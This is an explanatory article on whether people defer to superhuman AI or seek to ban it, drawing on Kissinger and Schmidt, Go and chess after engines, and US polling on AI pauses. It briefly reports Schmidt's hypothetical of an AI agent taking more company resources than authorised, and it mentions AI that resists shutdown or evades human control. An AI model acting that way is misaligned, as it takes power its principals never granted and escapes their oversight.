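# Public responses to AI that surpasses human capability: deference and prohibition

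## What are the two responses, and what does "surpassing human capability" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that once required human thought, such as reading a medical scan, translating a contract or proving a theorem. The best systems now outperform the best people at some of these tasks, and the public tends to respond in one of two ways. Some people treat AI as the authority. They take its answer over their own, hand it the work, or would let it govern. Others want governments to ban such systems.

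*Deference* means accepting an AI system's judgment in place of one's own, or letting the system decide. *Prohibition* means forbidding people, by rule or law, to build, deploy or use a kind of AI. Much ordinary use of AI involves neither. For example, a translator who uses a program to translate a contract and then corrects the draft is neither deferring to the program nor trying to ban it.

Deference and prohibition often start from the same belief, that AI is or soon will be better than people at something that matters. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has little reason to obey it or outlaw it, though a legislator may want to ban a credit-scoring program because it scores badly. The two sides disagree about what follows from AI's superiority, and much of their disagreement concerns human *flourishing*, or a life going well. Philosophers explain flourishing by pleasure, by satisfied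 desires, or by goods such as knowledge, skill and friendship. A doctor who always follows the software may cure more patients but slowly forget how to diagnose. Whether the extra cures justify the lost skill depends partly on which of those theories is right.

### One task, or nearly all of them

"Surpassing human capability" has two senses, and what it would mean to defer to a system or to ban it depends on which one is used.

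*Superhuman AI* outperforms the best people at a given task, which may be a narrow one. A good example is the antibiotic halicin, which features prominently in *The Age of AI* (2021), a book by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. According to a passage quoted in Ensemble Consulting Group's review of the book, MIT researchers trained a model on two thousand known molecules and then ran it over a library of 61,000 to find one that would work as an antibiotic, be non-toxic and look unlike any known antibiotic. Only one molecule met all three criteria. Doing that search by hand would have been too expensive for any team of chemists. Yet Kissinger and colleagues point out that the same model could not have found a cancer drug, because its makers had built it to measure only antibiotic effect.

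*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though laws and campaigns define it in different ways. No known system meets that description. One that did would presumably be better than people at chemistry, persuasion, military planning and the design of further AI, which is why some writers expect its effects to differ in kind from those of a narrow system, such as a program for screening molecules. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority over everyone else.

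In late 2026 AI stands somewhere between the two. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an OpenAI model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture in complexity theory open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated its agents' unaided success rate in October at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

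Even for a single task, whether a machine is "better than people" can depend on the measure chosen. Kissinger and colleagues give the example of trading firms that let algorithms buy and sell securities. The algorithms often earn far more than human traders, but occasionally they make errors larger than the worst human ones. They are superhuman if judged by average profit, but not if judged by their worst day. Everyone at least agrees that success in trading is measured in money. Sentencing a criminal or raising a child has no comparable measure, so people may dispute whether the machine is better at all before they consider whether to obey it.

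### Three ways to defer

The mildest form of deference is believing an AI's answer. A patient who thinks a mole is harmless changes her mind when she hears that software classifies it as a melanoma. She treats the software as an *epistemic authority*, a source so much better placed to know something that its judgment is a special reason for belief. Philosophers disagree about what she should then do with her own reasons. The *preemption* view holds that the authority's judgment replaces them, while the *total-evidence* view holds that it is one strong reason to weigh with the rest. Both views assume that she has thought about whom to trust. By contrast, the researchers Shaw and Nave use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

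Believing a machine is harder when nobody can follow its reasoning. *The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 essay in The Atlantic by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, compared AI to the oracle at Delphi, whose cryptic messages about human destiny people had to interpret. The comparison fits less well when people can test a system's output. A chemist can test a molecule in a dish without knowing why the model picked it, but a voter has no similar way to test a forecast about the effects of a tax.

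Delegation goes further than belief, because the person stops forming her own judgment and lets the system act. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, an essay of November 2025, Schmidt imagines a business owner who sets an AI agent to optimise a supply chain and leaves it running overnight. By morning the agent has taken far more company resources than the owner authorised, because more computing power helped it finish the job. The owner was asleep and never accepted a false statement, which is how delegation differs from belief. She is protected by her ability to notice what the agent is doing and take the task back.

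In both of these cases, the person who defers bears most of the risk. That changes when somebody gives a machine power over others. Interviewed about his later book, *Genesis*, in Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), Schmidt imagined an extreme case in which AI reasons better than people do, and somebody gives it a constitution and makes it the philosopher king, the wise and absolute ruler of ancient political thought. This leaves open who would write the constitution. Human societies also rely on compromise and tolerate some deviance, and Schmidt thought that people would revolt against a perfect computer that told them what to do. He concluded that he preferred democracy.

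His worry is about *legitimacy*, the right to make binding decisions for others. A superhuman score on a test of policy judgment would show that an AI has the skill to make those decisions, but not that it has the right. Deference also occurs in more ordinary cases than rule by a philosopher king. A bank that lets a program refuse loans has deferred on behalf of its applicants, who may never have agreed to it, and Kissinger and colleagues call the result "Kafkaesque" when no single human can explain the decision.

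### Three ways to prohibit

A ban on use allows a technology to exist but forbids using it for some purpose. *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (Reiss, 2025) recounts that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that there must always be a human in the nuclear chain of command. Their agreement rules out handing the launch decision to a machine but does not ban the machine itself. In The Atlantic, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher discussed a milder rule that would require human involvement in reading X-rays, so that software could assist but not work alone.

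Bans on development apply to research itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several components of an international halt, including nonproliferation of dangerous AI capabilities, careful science to determine which development is permissible, and monitoring of AI projects. A ban on use requires much less oversight. The same paper also gives a reason not to rely on a narrower ban that forbids only dangerous systems, which is that researchers understand AI systems too poorly to tell reliably which lines of work lead to *misaligned* AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from what its makers intended. If that is right, a narrow ban would miss some dangerous work, so a ban broad enough to be safe would also have to block a good deal of harmless research.

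A *moratorium*, or pause, is a prohibition meant to end after a set time or once stated conditions are met. The best-known proposal is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. As *Against Coercion* (2026) quotes it, the letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for "at least 6 months". It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Six months could pass without developers gaining that confidence. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions but no time limit, so it too is a moratorium, although it uses the word "prohibition". No pause followed the 2023 letter. This is evidence against the effectiveness of voluntary appeals, but weaker evidence against that of laws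 with penalties, which the episode did not test.

Sabotage and private refusal are close to prohibition but distinct from it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence in which a state that seeks a monopoly on power through AI can expect its rivals to disable its projects, for instance by cyberattack. Sabotage may stop a project, but no rule has forbidden the project. Kissinger and colleagues expect that some people will privately reject AI entirely, as the Amish reject much modern technology, and will find that life lonely and perhaps impossible once AI is used throughout government and commerce. They mean this as a description, but it also gives objectors a reason to seek public rules, since people who want to live without AI will need a law if they can't opt out alone.

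### Where the contrast comes from

Both responses are older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has outlawed its machines. Centuries earlier, a learned professor had argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals had and would eventually supplant humankind. Another Erewhonian writer objected that machines are extra limbs of the human body, but the professor's view prevailed. The Erewhonians destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they chose by haggling, and forbade further invention. Butler was writing satire, but anyone who drafts a real ban also has to decide which machines it covers.

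People have imagined rule by computer since the first computers were built. In December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle, reviewing Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, imagined a *machine à gouverner* that might make up for the inadequacy of human brains in politics. He found the prospect both alarming and attractive. Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the danger was some person or group using the machine to control everyone else, rather than the machine itself.

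The current form of the contrast comes largely from Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher. In *The Age of AI* they wrote that people can constrain AI, partner with it, or defer to it. They call the first option "confining" in one passage and "constrain" in another, and Schmidt said "resist" in an interview with Newsweek. None of these words quite means prohibition, just as a speed limit constrains cars without forbidding them. In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in The Wall Street Journal, they called deferring to AI and resisting it "extreme reactions" and recommended a middle course, in which people shape AI with human values.

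The scheme is not entirely neutral. The three authors had already declared in The Atlantic that the AI revolution was "unstoppable" and that attempts to halt it would cede the future to braver people. They accept that societies may need to agree on limits to particular uses, including military ones. Their "constrain" therefore leaves room for bans on use but hardly any for bans on development, which they rule out by predicting that AI can't be stopped, without arguing that such bans would be bad.

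Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a hostile review of the book, makes this determinism its main complaint, and the complaint is fair. The reviewer also claims that the book invites deference and a step back toward an "Age of Faith", but the evidence for this is weaker. The review quotes the book as saying that failure to apply a superior AI may come to look "perverse or even negligent", but its ellipsis removes the qualification that people might apply the AI "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", which would make it a partner. The reviewer also says that the authors want people to accept unexplained refusals of credit, a claim that is hard to reconcile with their remark about Kafka.

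Kissinger and Schmidt returned to the subject with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, in *Genesis* (2024), which Kissinger finished shortly before his death in 2023. Its closing pages, quoted in Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, say that "neither blind faith nor unjustified fear" can support an effective strategy. As for faith, the three men fear that people who cannot see how AI reaches its conclusions may slide into "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024). Schmidt told Michigan Public more bluntly that people may turn the new intelligence into a religion or go to war against it.

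The middle course in *Genesis* is closer to deference than the slogan suggests. In extracts Losey quotes from the chapter on security, *Genesis* says that in diplomacy and defence only AI can successfully manage some of the risks of AI. It says people will accept a machine's impartiality there much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. But a couple can usually dismiss the mediator, and a state might not be able to dismiss a system its defence had come to depend on. Elsewhere, *Genesis* insists that humans keep the power of conscious choice.

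### Holding both at once

One person can hold both attitudes without contradiction, because deference and prohibition apply to particular tasks and particular kinds of system. A radiologist may accept a program's reading of a scan but want a treaty that keeps programs away from nuclear weapons, because a second scan can expose a misreading and nothing can undo a launch. Someone else may use AI all day for programming and support a moratorium on superintelligence, because he trusts a tool he can check but not a system that nobody could check.

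Deference and prohibition become harder to combine as deference spreads. A person who takes an AI system's word on every factual question will have to take its word on whether it is dangerous, and then she can no longer judge for herself whether to ban it. People who defer less can still decide case by case whether to do so. Kissinger and colleagues ask whether, in an airline or car emergency, the AI copilot should defer to the human or the human to the copilot. The answer could reasonably differ between an engine fire, where time is short and the procedure is known, and a decision about which of two crowded places to crash into.

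## What happened in chess and Go once machines could not be beaten?

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go, a far more complex board game, the best players could still beat computers until 2016. Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for longer than almost anyone else. Because every move is recorded in both games, researchers can compare what players do with what they say about it.

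### Lee Sedol's defeat

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 the South Korean Lee Sedol, who won 18 international titles in his career, played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. Lee recalled in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory, but he lost four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to *From games to biology and beyond*, an anniversary essay by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2026). In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked so strange that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

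Lee retired in November 2019. CNN (2019) reported him saying that even if he fought his way back to number one, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He attributed his one win against AlphaGo to a bug in Google's code. By then, a later version of AlphaGo, which had taught itself without studying any human games, had won 100 games to none against the version that beat Lee.

Lee's later complaints concern the game more than his own rank. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy playing, and that people's awe for creativity and originality had largely vanished since AI appeared (*Lee Sedol*, The Asia Business Daily). He went further in a 2026 MIT Technology Review feature by Michelle Kim, saying that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art (reprinted in Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go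 players are all thinking alike*).

Lee withdrew rather than defer to the machine or ask anyone to ban it. His response is closer to the private refusal that Kissinger and colleagues expected of some people. His remark about the answer key implies that the players who stayed are copying, which researchers can test using game records, though no study could show that he was wrong to stop enjoying Go.

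### Better moves, at least early in the game

One large study of those records found that professionals improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, PNAS, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

To grade a human player's move, researchers gave the same position to KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. KataGo picked its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97.

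A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move at which it differs from every earlier recorded game, so a game that differs sooner scores higher. If an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, move 10 is the novel move and the score is 60 minus 10, or 50.

The quality of professional play was comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Novel moves improved most. Before superhuman AI, a novel move was about 0.61 percentage points worse than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points. Familiar moves improved too, by about 0.6 points. That is small for a single move, but it can add up over the thirty moves each player makes in the first sixty.

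Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised moves from KataGo or similar programs. They removed every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found a similar rise in quality among the remaining 60%. (The essayist Henrik Karlsson misreads these figures as meaning that 40% of the improvement could have come from memory; they are shares of all moves.) Quality also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games no longer follow any previously recorded game by move 21. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games that an AI played against itself and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that human moves copied from those games would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

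A competitive Go player writing as tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these checks rely on an idea from chess that doesn't work in Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, while Go players memorise patterns in the corners and along the sides, which hardly affect one another early in the game. One of the writer's practice games matched nothing in a database of 80,000 games from move 7 onward, yet every move up to move 36 was one the player had memorised for that part of the board. Players also know several of the engine's good moves in common positions, so a move that differs from its first choice may still come from memory.

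I find no answer to this in the published checks, all of which define a new position by the whole board.

A player who memorises patterns still needs judgment to choose the one that suits the rest of the board. But the later stages of the game give the sceptics more support. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) covered whole games and found that professionals had moved closer to the AI's standard only in moves 1 to 50, with no such change in moves 51 to 140. The average game in the data lasted 216 moves. Professionals clearly open better than they used to, but there is little evidence that they play the rest of the game better.

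### Why the gains came after AlphaGo

AlphaGo's victory did not itself improve human play by much. Shin, Kim and Kim examined 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020, and found little change in the year and a half after Lee's defeat. The improvement began after October 2017, when an open-source engine called Leela Zero came out. (An *engine* is a program that plays the game and evaluates positions.)

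DeepMind had released some of AlphaGo's games but not the program, so professionals could only study its moves and argue about what they meant. Leela Zero and the study tools that programmers built around it showed players the engine's candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the sequence it predicted would follow. Players could also try their own moves and see how the engine would refute them.

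South Korea's compulsory military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months for men, provided a comparison group. Conscripts had little time to study with an engine and no powerful computer to run one. Professionals who were serving when the engines appeared did not improve significantly. Relative to them, the other players cut their average loss per move by about 0.28 percentage points. Service alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not fall behind in the same way. However, conscripts could enter at most one tournament a month, so there are few games to compare.

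Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from a machine's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. But open engines gave players both the analysis and an unlimited supply of examples. Karlsson suspects that the examples mattered more, and that players absorbed patterns through exposure without working out the reasons. A strong amateur replied to his essay that the two go together. When a player asks the engine why an obvious reply fails, the answer both explains the move and provides another example. The conscripts had neither the analysis nor the examples, so the comparison with them can't show which mattered more.

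### How much do players copy?

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, is nicknamed "Shintelligence" and spends most of his waking hours before a match studying KataGo's suggestions. According to the feature that Griffin reprinted, a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk (Go) League found that his moves matched the AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%.

Shin Jin-seo's match rate is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. In the PNAS data, which go back to 1950, professionals matched KataGo's first choice about 40% of the time in the first 60 moves. The two percentages can't be compared directly because they cover different stretches of the game, but good players clearly often find the engine's move without having seen it first. Shin's rate may be higher partly because he is better than everyone else.

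Go openings provide stronger evidence. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines *joseki*, the standard patterns that players use in the corners, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a quarter of the board. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns together made up 8–13% of those played. After the first strong public engine appeared in 2017, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The most common pattern of the AI era had hardly ever been played before, but it soon made up 18.7% of the total. A standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, roughly equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

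The best players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals played, and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth played. Choi and colleagues think that stronger players are better able to understand an engine's moves without explanations. They also found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation helps little.

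Novelty and uniformity could rise together because the two studies measure different things. A whole-board sequence can be new even if every corner contains a familiar pattern, so Lee's answer key is a fair description of the corners but not of the whole game. Professionals abandoned much of the old repertoire, adopted a smaller one from the engines, and combined its parts in new ways.

Players disagree about the result. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was tiring and painful. Kim Chae-young, a leading female player, had to abandon intuitions she had built over years, and describes learning from KataGo as developing a gut feeling rather than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says top players can imitate the engine's moves but have not yet worked out the general principles behind them.

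These players are deferring to the engine, since they accept moves they can't justify. But they do this mostly in training, and during a game they must choose their moves alone. They also sometimes disagree with the engine. In an August 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse recalled that Shin Jin-seo, commenting on his own games, sometimes calls a KataGo recommendation an error and gives the move he thinks is correct. Morse worries about weak players, who now declare a move right or wrong with far too much confidence because the engine agrees with them.

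### Who gets a good teacher

Before engines, ambitious players needed access to stronger humans. According to Nam, in South Korea that meant studying under top male players and competing in male circles that women found hard to enter. Now anyone can have an engine analyse their games. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim, the only woman in the tournament, won the postseason playoffs of the Korean Go League.

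Kim told MIT Technology Review that using AI to analyse men's games had broken a psychological barrier, because she could now see mistakes by top men who had seemed invincible. Two careers are too few to show how much of women's progress is due to engines, but it is plausible that engines helped, and women are not the only players who benefit. Morse says that a player in his position once probably had to move to Asia to find enough strong opponents to test an idea, but can now test it with KataGo at home.

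Lee had been at the top, and he lost his reason for playing when the engine took away his standing as a source of new ideas. Kim gained confidence from the same engine because she had been outside the circles where those ideas circulated.

### The 2026 series against KataGo

In July 2026, ten years after Lee's defeat, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times reported that he lost the first and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Many experts had said beforehand that even one win would be a success, and some analysts thought he might need a six-stone handicap. After losing to the South Korean program HanDol in January 2019, when he was 18, Shin had said that his generation would find it hard to win even if they worked at it, according to Aju News.

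With a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White moves, an advantage Morse values at about 18 points. Shin Jin-seo started the last of his three games against KataGo with an 18.5-point advantage and an estimated 99% chance of winning. That estimate presumably assumes that Black will play about as well as an engine, since Shin had the same two stones in every game and still lost one. In his best game, KataGo reduced his lead by seven points. At that rate he would have lost an even game by about seven points, although Morse thinks he gave up many of those points deliberately to keep the position simple.

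Even the handicap result calls for caution. Morse told Lantz that the organisers appear to have turned down some of KataGo's settings, including one that makes it play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. Another strong engine, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, though the professionals get only a minute per move. Shin Jin-seo said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

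Still, the series shows how much a decade of studying with AI can help a human player. In the second game he steered into a long and notoriously difficult corner pattern that he had studied with KataGo. KataGo played as if he would have to work out the complications during the game, but he knew the answers by heart. The commentator Park Jeong-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

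Superhuman engines can also have weaknesses that a much weaker player can exploit. The journalist Choi Seung-woo reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023. Professionals had been studying with KataGo for years while it had this serious weakness. Its developers have since trained it on the positions it misjudged, and Morse says that the trick no longer works.

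### Chess bans the engine and trusts it

Chess combines prohibition of engines with deference to them. The Laws of Chess, published by the international federation FIDE, forbid players to use any outside source of information or advice during a game. A player can lose the game just for carrying a phone or another unapproved electronic device in the playing venue, and the arbiter may inspect bags and clothing. After the game, players use engines to find their mistakes. Many broadcasts show spectators an evaluation bar, which displays an engine's assessment of who is winning.

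Chess players are banned from using engines while they are playing. The rule applies to nobody else, and it works without a ban on the engines themselves. Players want to find out which of them is better, and an engine would spoil the test because its advice is so good. This justification doesn't depend on the engine being dangerous or unreliable.

The ban on engine use is much harder to enforce online. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) cite figures from the website Chess.com, which was then closing more than 500 accounts a day for engine use. It had caught almost half a million cheats in its history, including 42 grandmasters, who hold the highest rank in chess.

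Authorities that ban players from using engines may need engines to enforce the ban. In September 2020 a 13-year-old Go professional used an AI program in an online match against a much stronger player, and she confessed two months later. Shin, Kim and Kim compared her first 50 moves with an engine's choices and found an average loss of 1.02 percentage points per move, against 2.35 in her 51 other games. This method should become less reliable as honest players learn to play more like engines.

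Karlsson writes that chess became more popular than ever after Deep Blue, though he gives no figures. Chess.com announced its 100-millionth member in December 2022, but registered accounts are a poor measure of how many people play, and no comparable count exists for 1997. The internet, the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy also brought in players, so nobody can credit the engines with the growth. The growth is still evidence against the prediction that people lose interest in an activity once a machine does it better.

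### Where the comparison breaks down

People can adapt to a superior machine more easily in chess and Go than in most fields, because the rules stay the same and the winner is clear. Even so, players and researchers still disagree about how much professionals have learned and how much they have memorised, despite having millions of recorded moves and superhuman programs such as KataGo to grade them. A ministry that uses AI to help set policy will usually have no comparable program to grade its officials.

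Mistakes in a game also do little harm. Kim could discard her old intuitions and lose some games while she built new ones, whereas a doctor who loses skill by relying on software may harm patients. The low stakes help the ban on engines too, because a cheat who gets through spoils only a game or a tournament, and the organisers can try to do better next time. A ban on a technology that might cause a catastrophe would have to fail less often than the ban on engines does in online chess, where cheats get through every day.

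Above all, the audience wants to watch people. Park says games between AI programs are not much fun for fans because they are too complex to follow and too flawless to be thrilling. This preference for people protects Shin Jin-seo's living, even though anyone can download a stronger program for free. It may also protect musicians and athletes, but probably not tax advisers, because most of their clients only want a correct return.

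## What does the public say it wants?

Chess fans show what they prefer by what they watch, but to learn what people want from AI in general, researchers mostly have to ask them. The headline results look contradictory, though most of the contradictions disappear when one reads the survey questions. About two-thirds of Americans support pausing the most advanced AI, but hardly any want to stop AI altogether, and only a fifth choose a ban when pollsters also offer strict regulation as an option. People around the world supposedly trust chatbots more than politicians, but very few want a chatbot to make political decisions.

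### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, commissioned one of the more detailed surveys, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. After reading a description of "superhuman AI", the survey's name for superintelligence, 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. That 64% consists of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it once there is proof that it is safe and controllable.

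*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the survey, also reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. This figure is easy to confuse with the first 64%. Respondents could support more than one policy, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% must have supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but their answers don't show which they would choose if they could have only one.

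Other pollsters have found similar support for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in July and August 2025 favoured a pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it.

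That proposal combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result can't show how many people would support the ban alone. Support might be far lower, since 30% answered "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll. But that figure may understate support for this ban, because Common Dreams describes the bill's target as AI that surpasses human cognition and resists human attempts to shut it down. Someone who would accept a safe superintelligence could still want to ban that kind forever.

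In all these polls, people judged a pause or ban without having to give up anything else for it. The AI Policy Institute made them choose. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and offered three policies in pairs:

- Under "no regulation", users alone would be responsible for illegal activity.
- Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models.
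- Under "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

Respondents preferred guardrails to both the ban (66% to 21%) and no regulation (78% to 8%). They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The AI Policy Institute's report on the results, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition. Its questions about data centres support this reading, since 57% preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative came with guardrails. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar preference on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements: 38% of adults wanted a ban, 45% wanted a disclosure rule, and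 11% wanted no regulation.

In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That sounds like a conditional ban, and it seems to conflict with the same sample's preference for guardrails over a ban. At least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with the statement and preferred guardrails.

These voters weren't necessarily confused. The proposed ban covered every system more powerful than today's, including many that would still be less capable than people. The guardrails, as the pollsters worded them, would also prevent AI from "evading human control". Anyone who believed this could expect protection without a ban. Advocates of prohibition doubt that companies can deliver such guardrails, but the pollsters did not ask voters whether they shared that doubt. A better test would ask voters to choose between a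 ban and guardrails that might fail.

Other polls cover the pace of AI development. In October 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Someone who answered "too fast" might want a ban, a tax on computing power or no government action.

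CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But very few wanted to stop AI completely, because respondents expected medical discoveries and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They preferred to slow it down. Stopping AI completely would presumably include stopping the programs people already use, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect.

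| Poll | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superintelligence | 30% never, about 34% only once proved safe |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on stronger AI, or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Data for Progress in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause plus a superintelligence ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
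| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop AI as a whole | Slow down; very few want a full stop |
| AP-NORC in Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

A single voter could give the most popular answer in all five polls. Suppose she thinks AI is developing too fast but likes her translation app, so she wants to slow AI down without stopping it. She thinks nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe, and she supports the Sanders–Casar proposal when a pollster describes it. But when another pollster asks her to choose between a ban and guardrails that would keep AI under control, she chooses the guardrails.

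These polls would support a campaigner who says most Americans want superintelligence delayed until it is proven safe, or a company that says most voters prefer regulation to a ban. None of them supports the claim that the public wants to abolish AI or leave it unregulated.

### Sponsors and their questions

Two of the sponsors campaign on the issue. The Future of Life Institute organises appeals for a pause, and its summary calls the survey results "a clear mandate" for lawmakers and industry to proceed cautiously. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* describes the institute's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for AI oversight, given the catastrophic risks of superintelligence. The institute has a sister organisation that lobbies for such policies. Data for Progress was polling on a bill from two progressive legislators.

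Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll, found the same size majority for a pause as the sponsors' polling, so the sponsors did not create that majority. Verasight's wording was not neutral, however, because it told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and gave no argument against it.

A sponsor has more influence over which alternatives people get to consider. The Future of Life Institute never made respondents choose between a pause and regulation, the choice that cut support for a ban to 21%. The AI Policy Institute wants mandatory oversight, and its wording favoured it. Its report describes the central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the three pairs contains no argument against guardrails and mentions no cost. The institute did set out the critics' case in three other questions, which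 each asked whether voters supported a single form of testing or review. Support ranged from 59% to 71%, below the 78% who preferred guardrails to no regulation.

### What people are afraid of

Most supporters of an AI pause may have reasons other than the usual argument for banning superintelligence, which is that people might lose control of it and die. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%) or eliminate many jobs (65%).

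In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superintelligence. The two figures are compatible, since a small chance of extinction could be reason enough.

Whittaker (2026) also concluded that voters worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. The report, *Proceed with Caution*, describes a July survey of 1,000 registered voters for the think tank Third Way. These priorities could weaken support for a ban on superintelligence. For example, a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a narrow driving system might stop supporting the ban once he noticed that it did little for him.

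Most Americans also worry about too much deference to AI. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it.

### Few people want AI to decide alone

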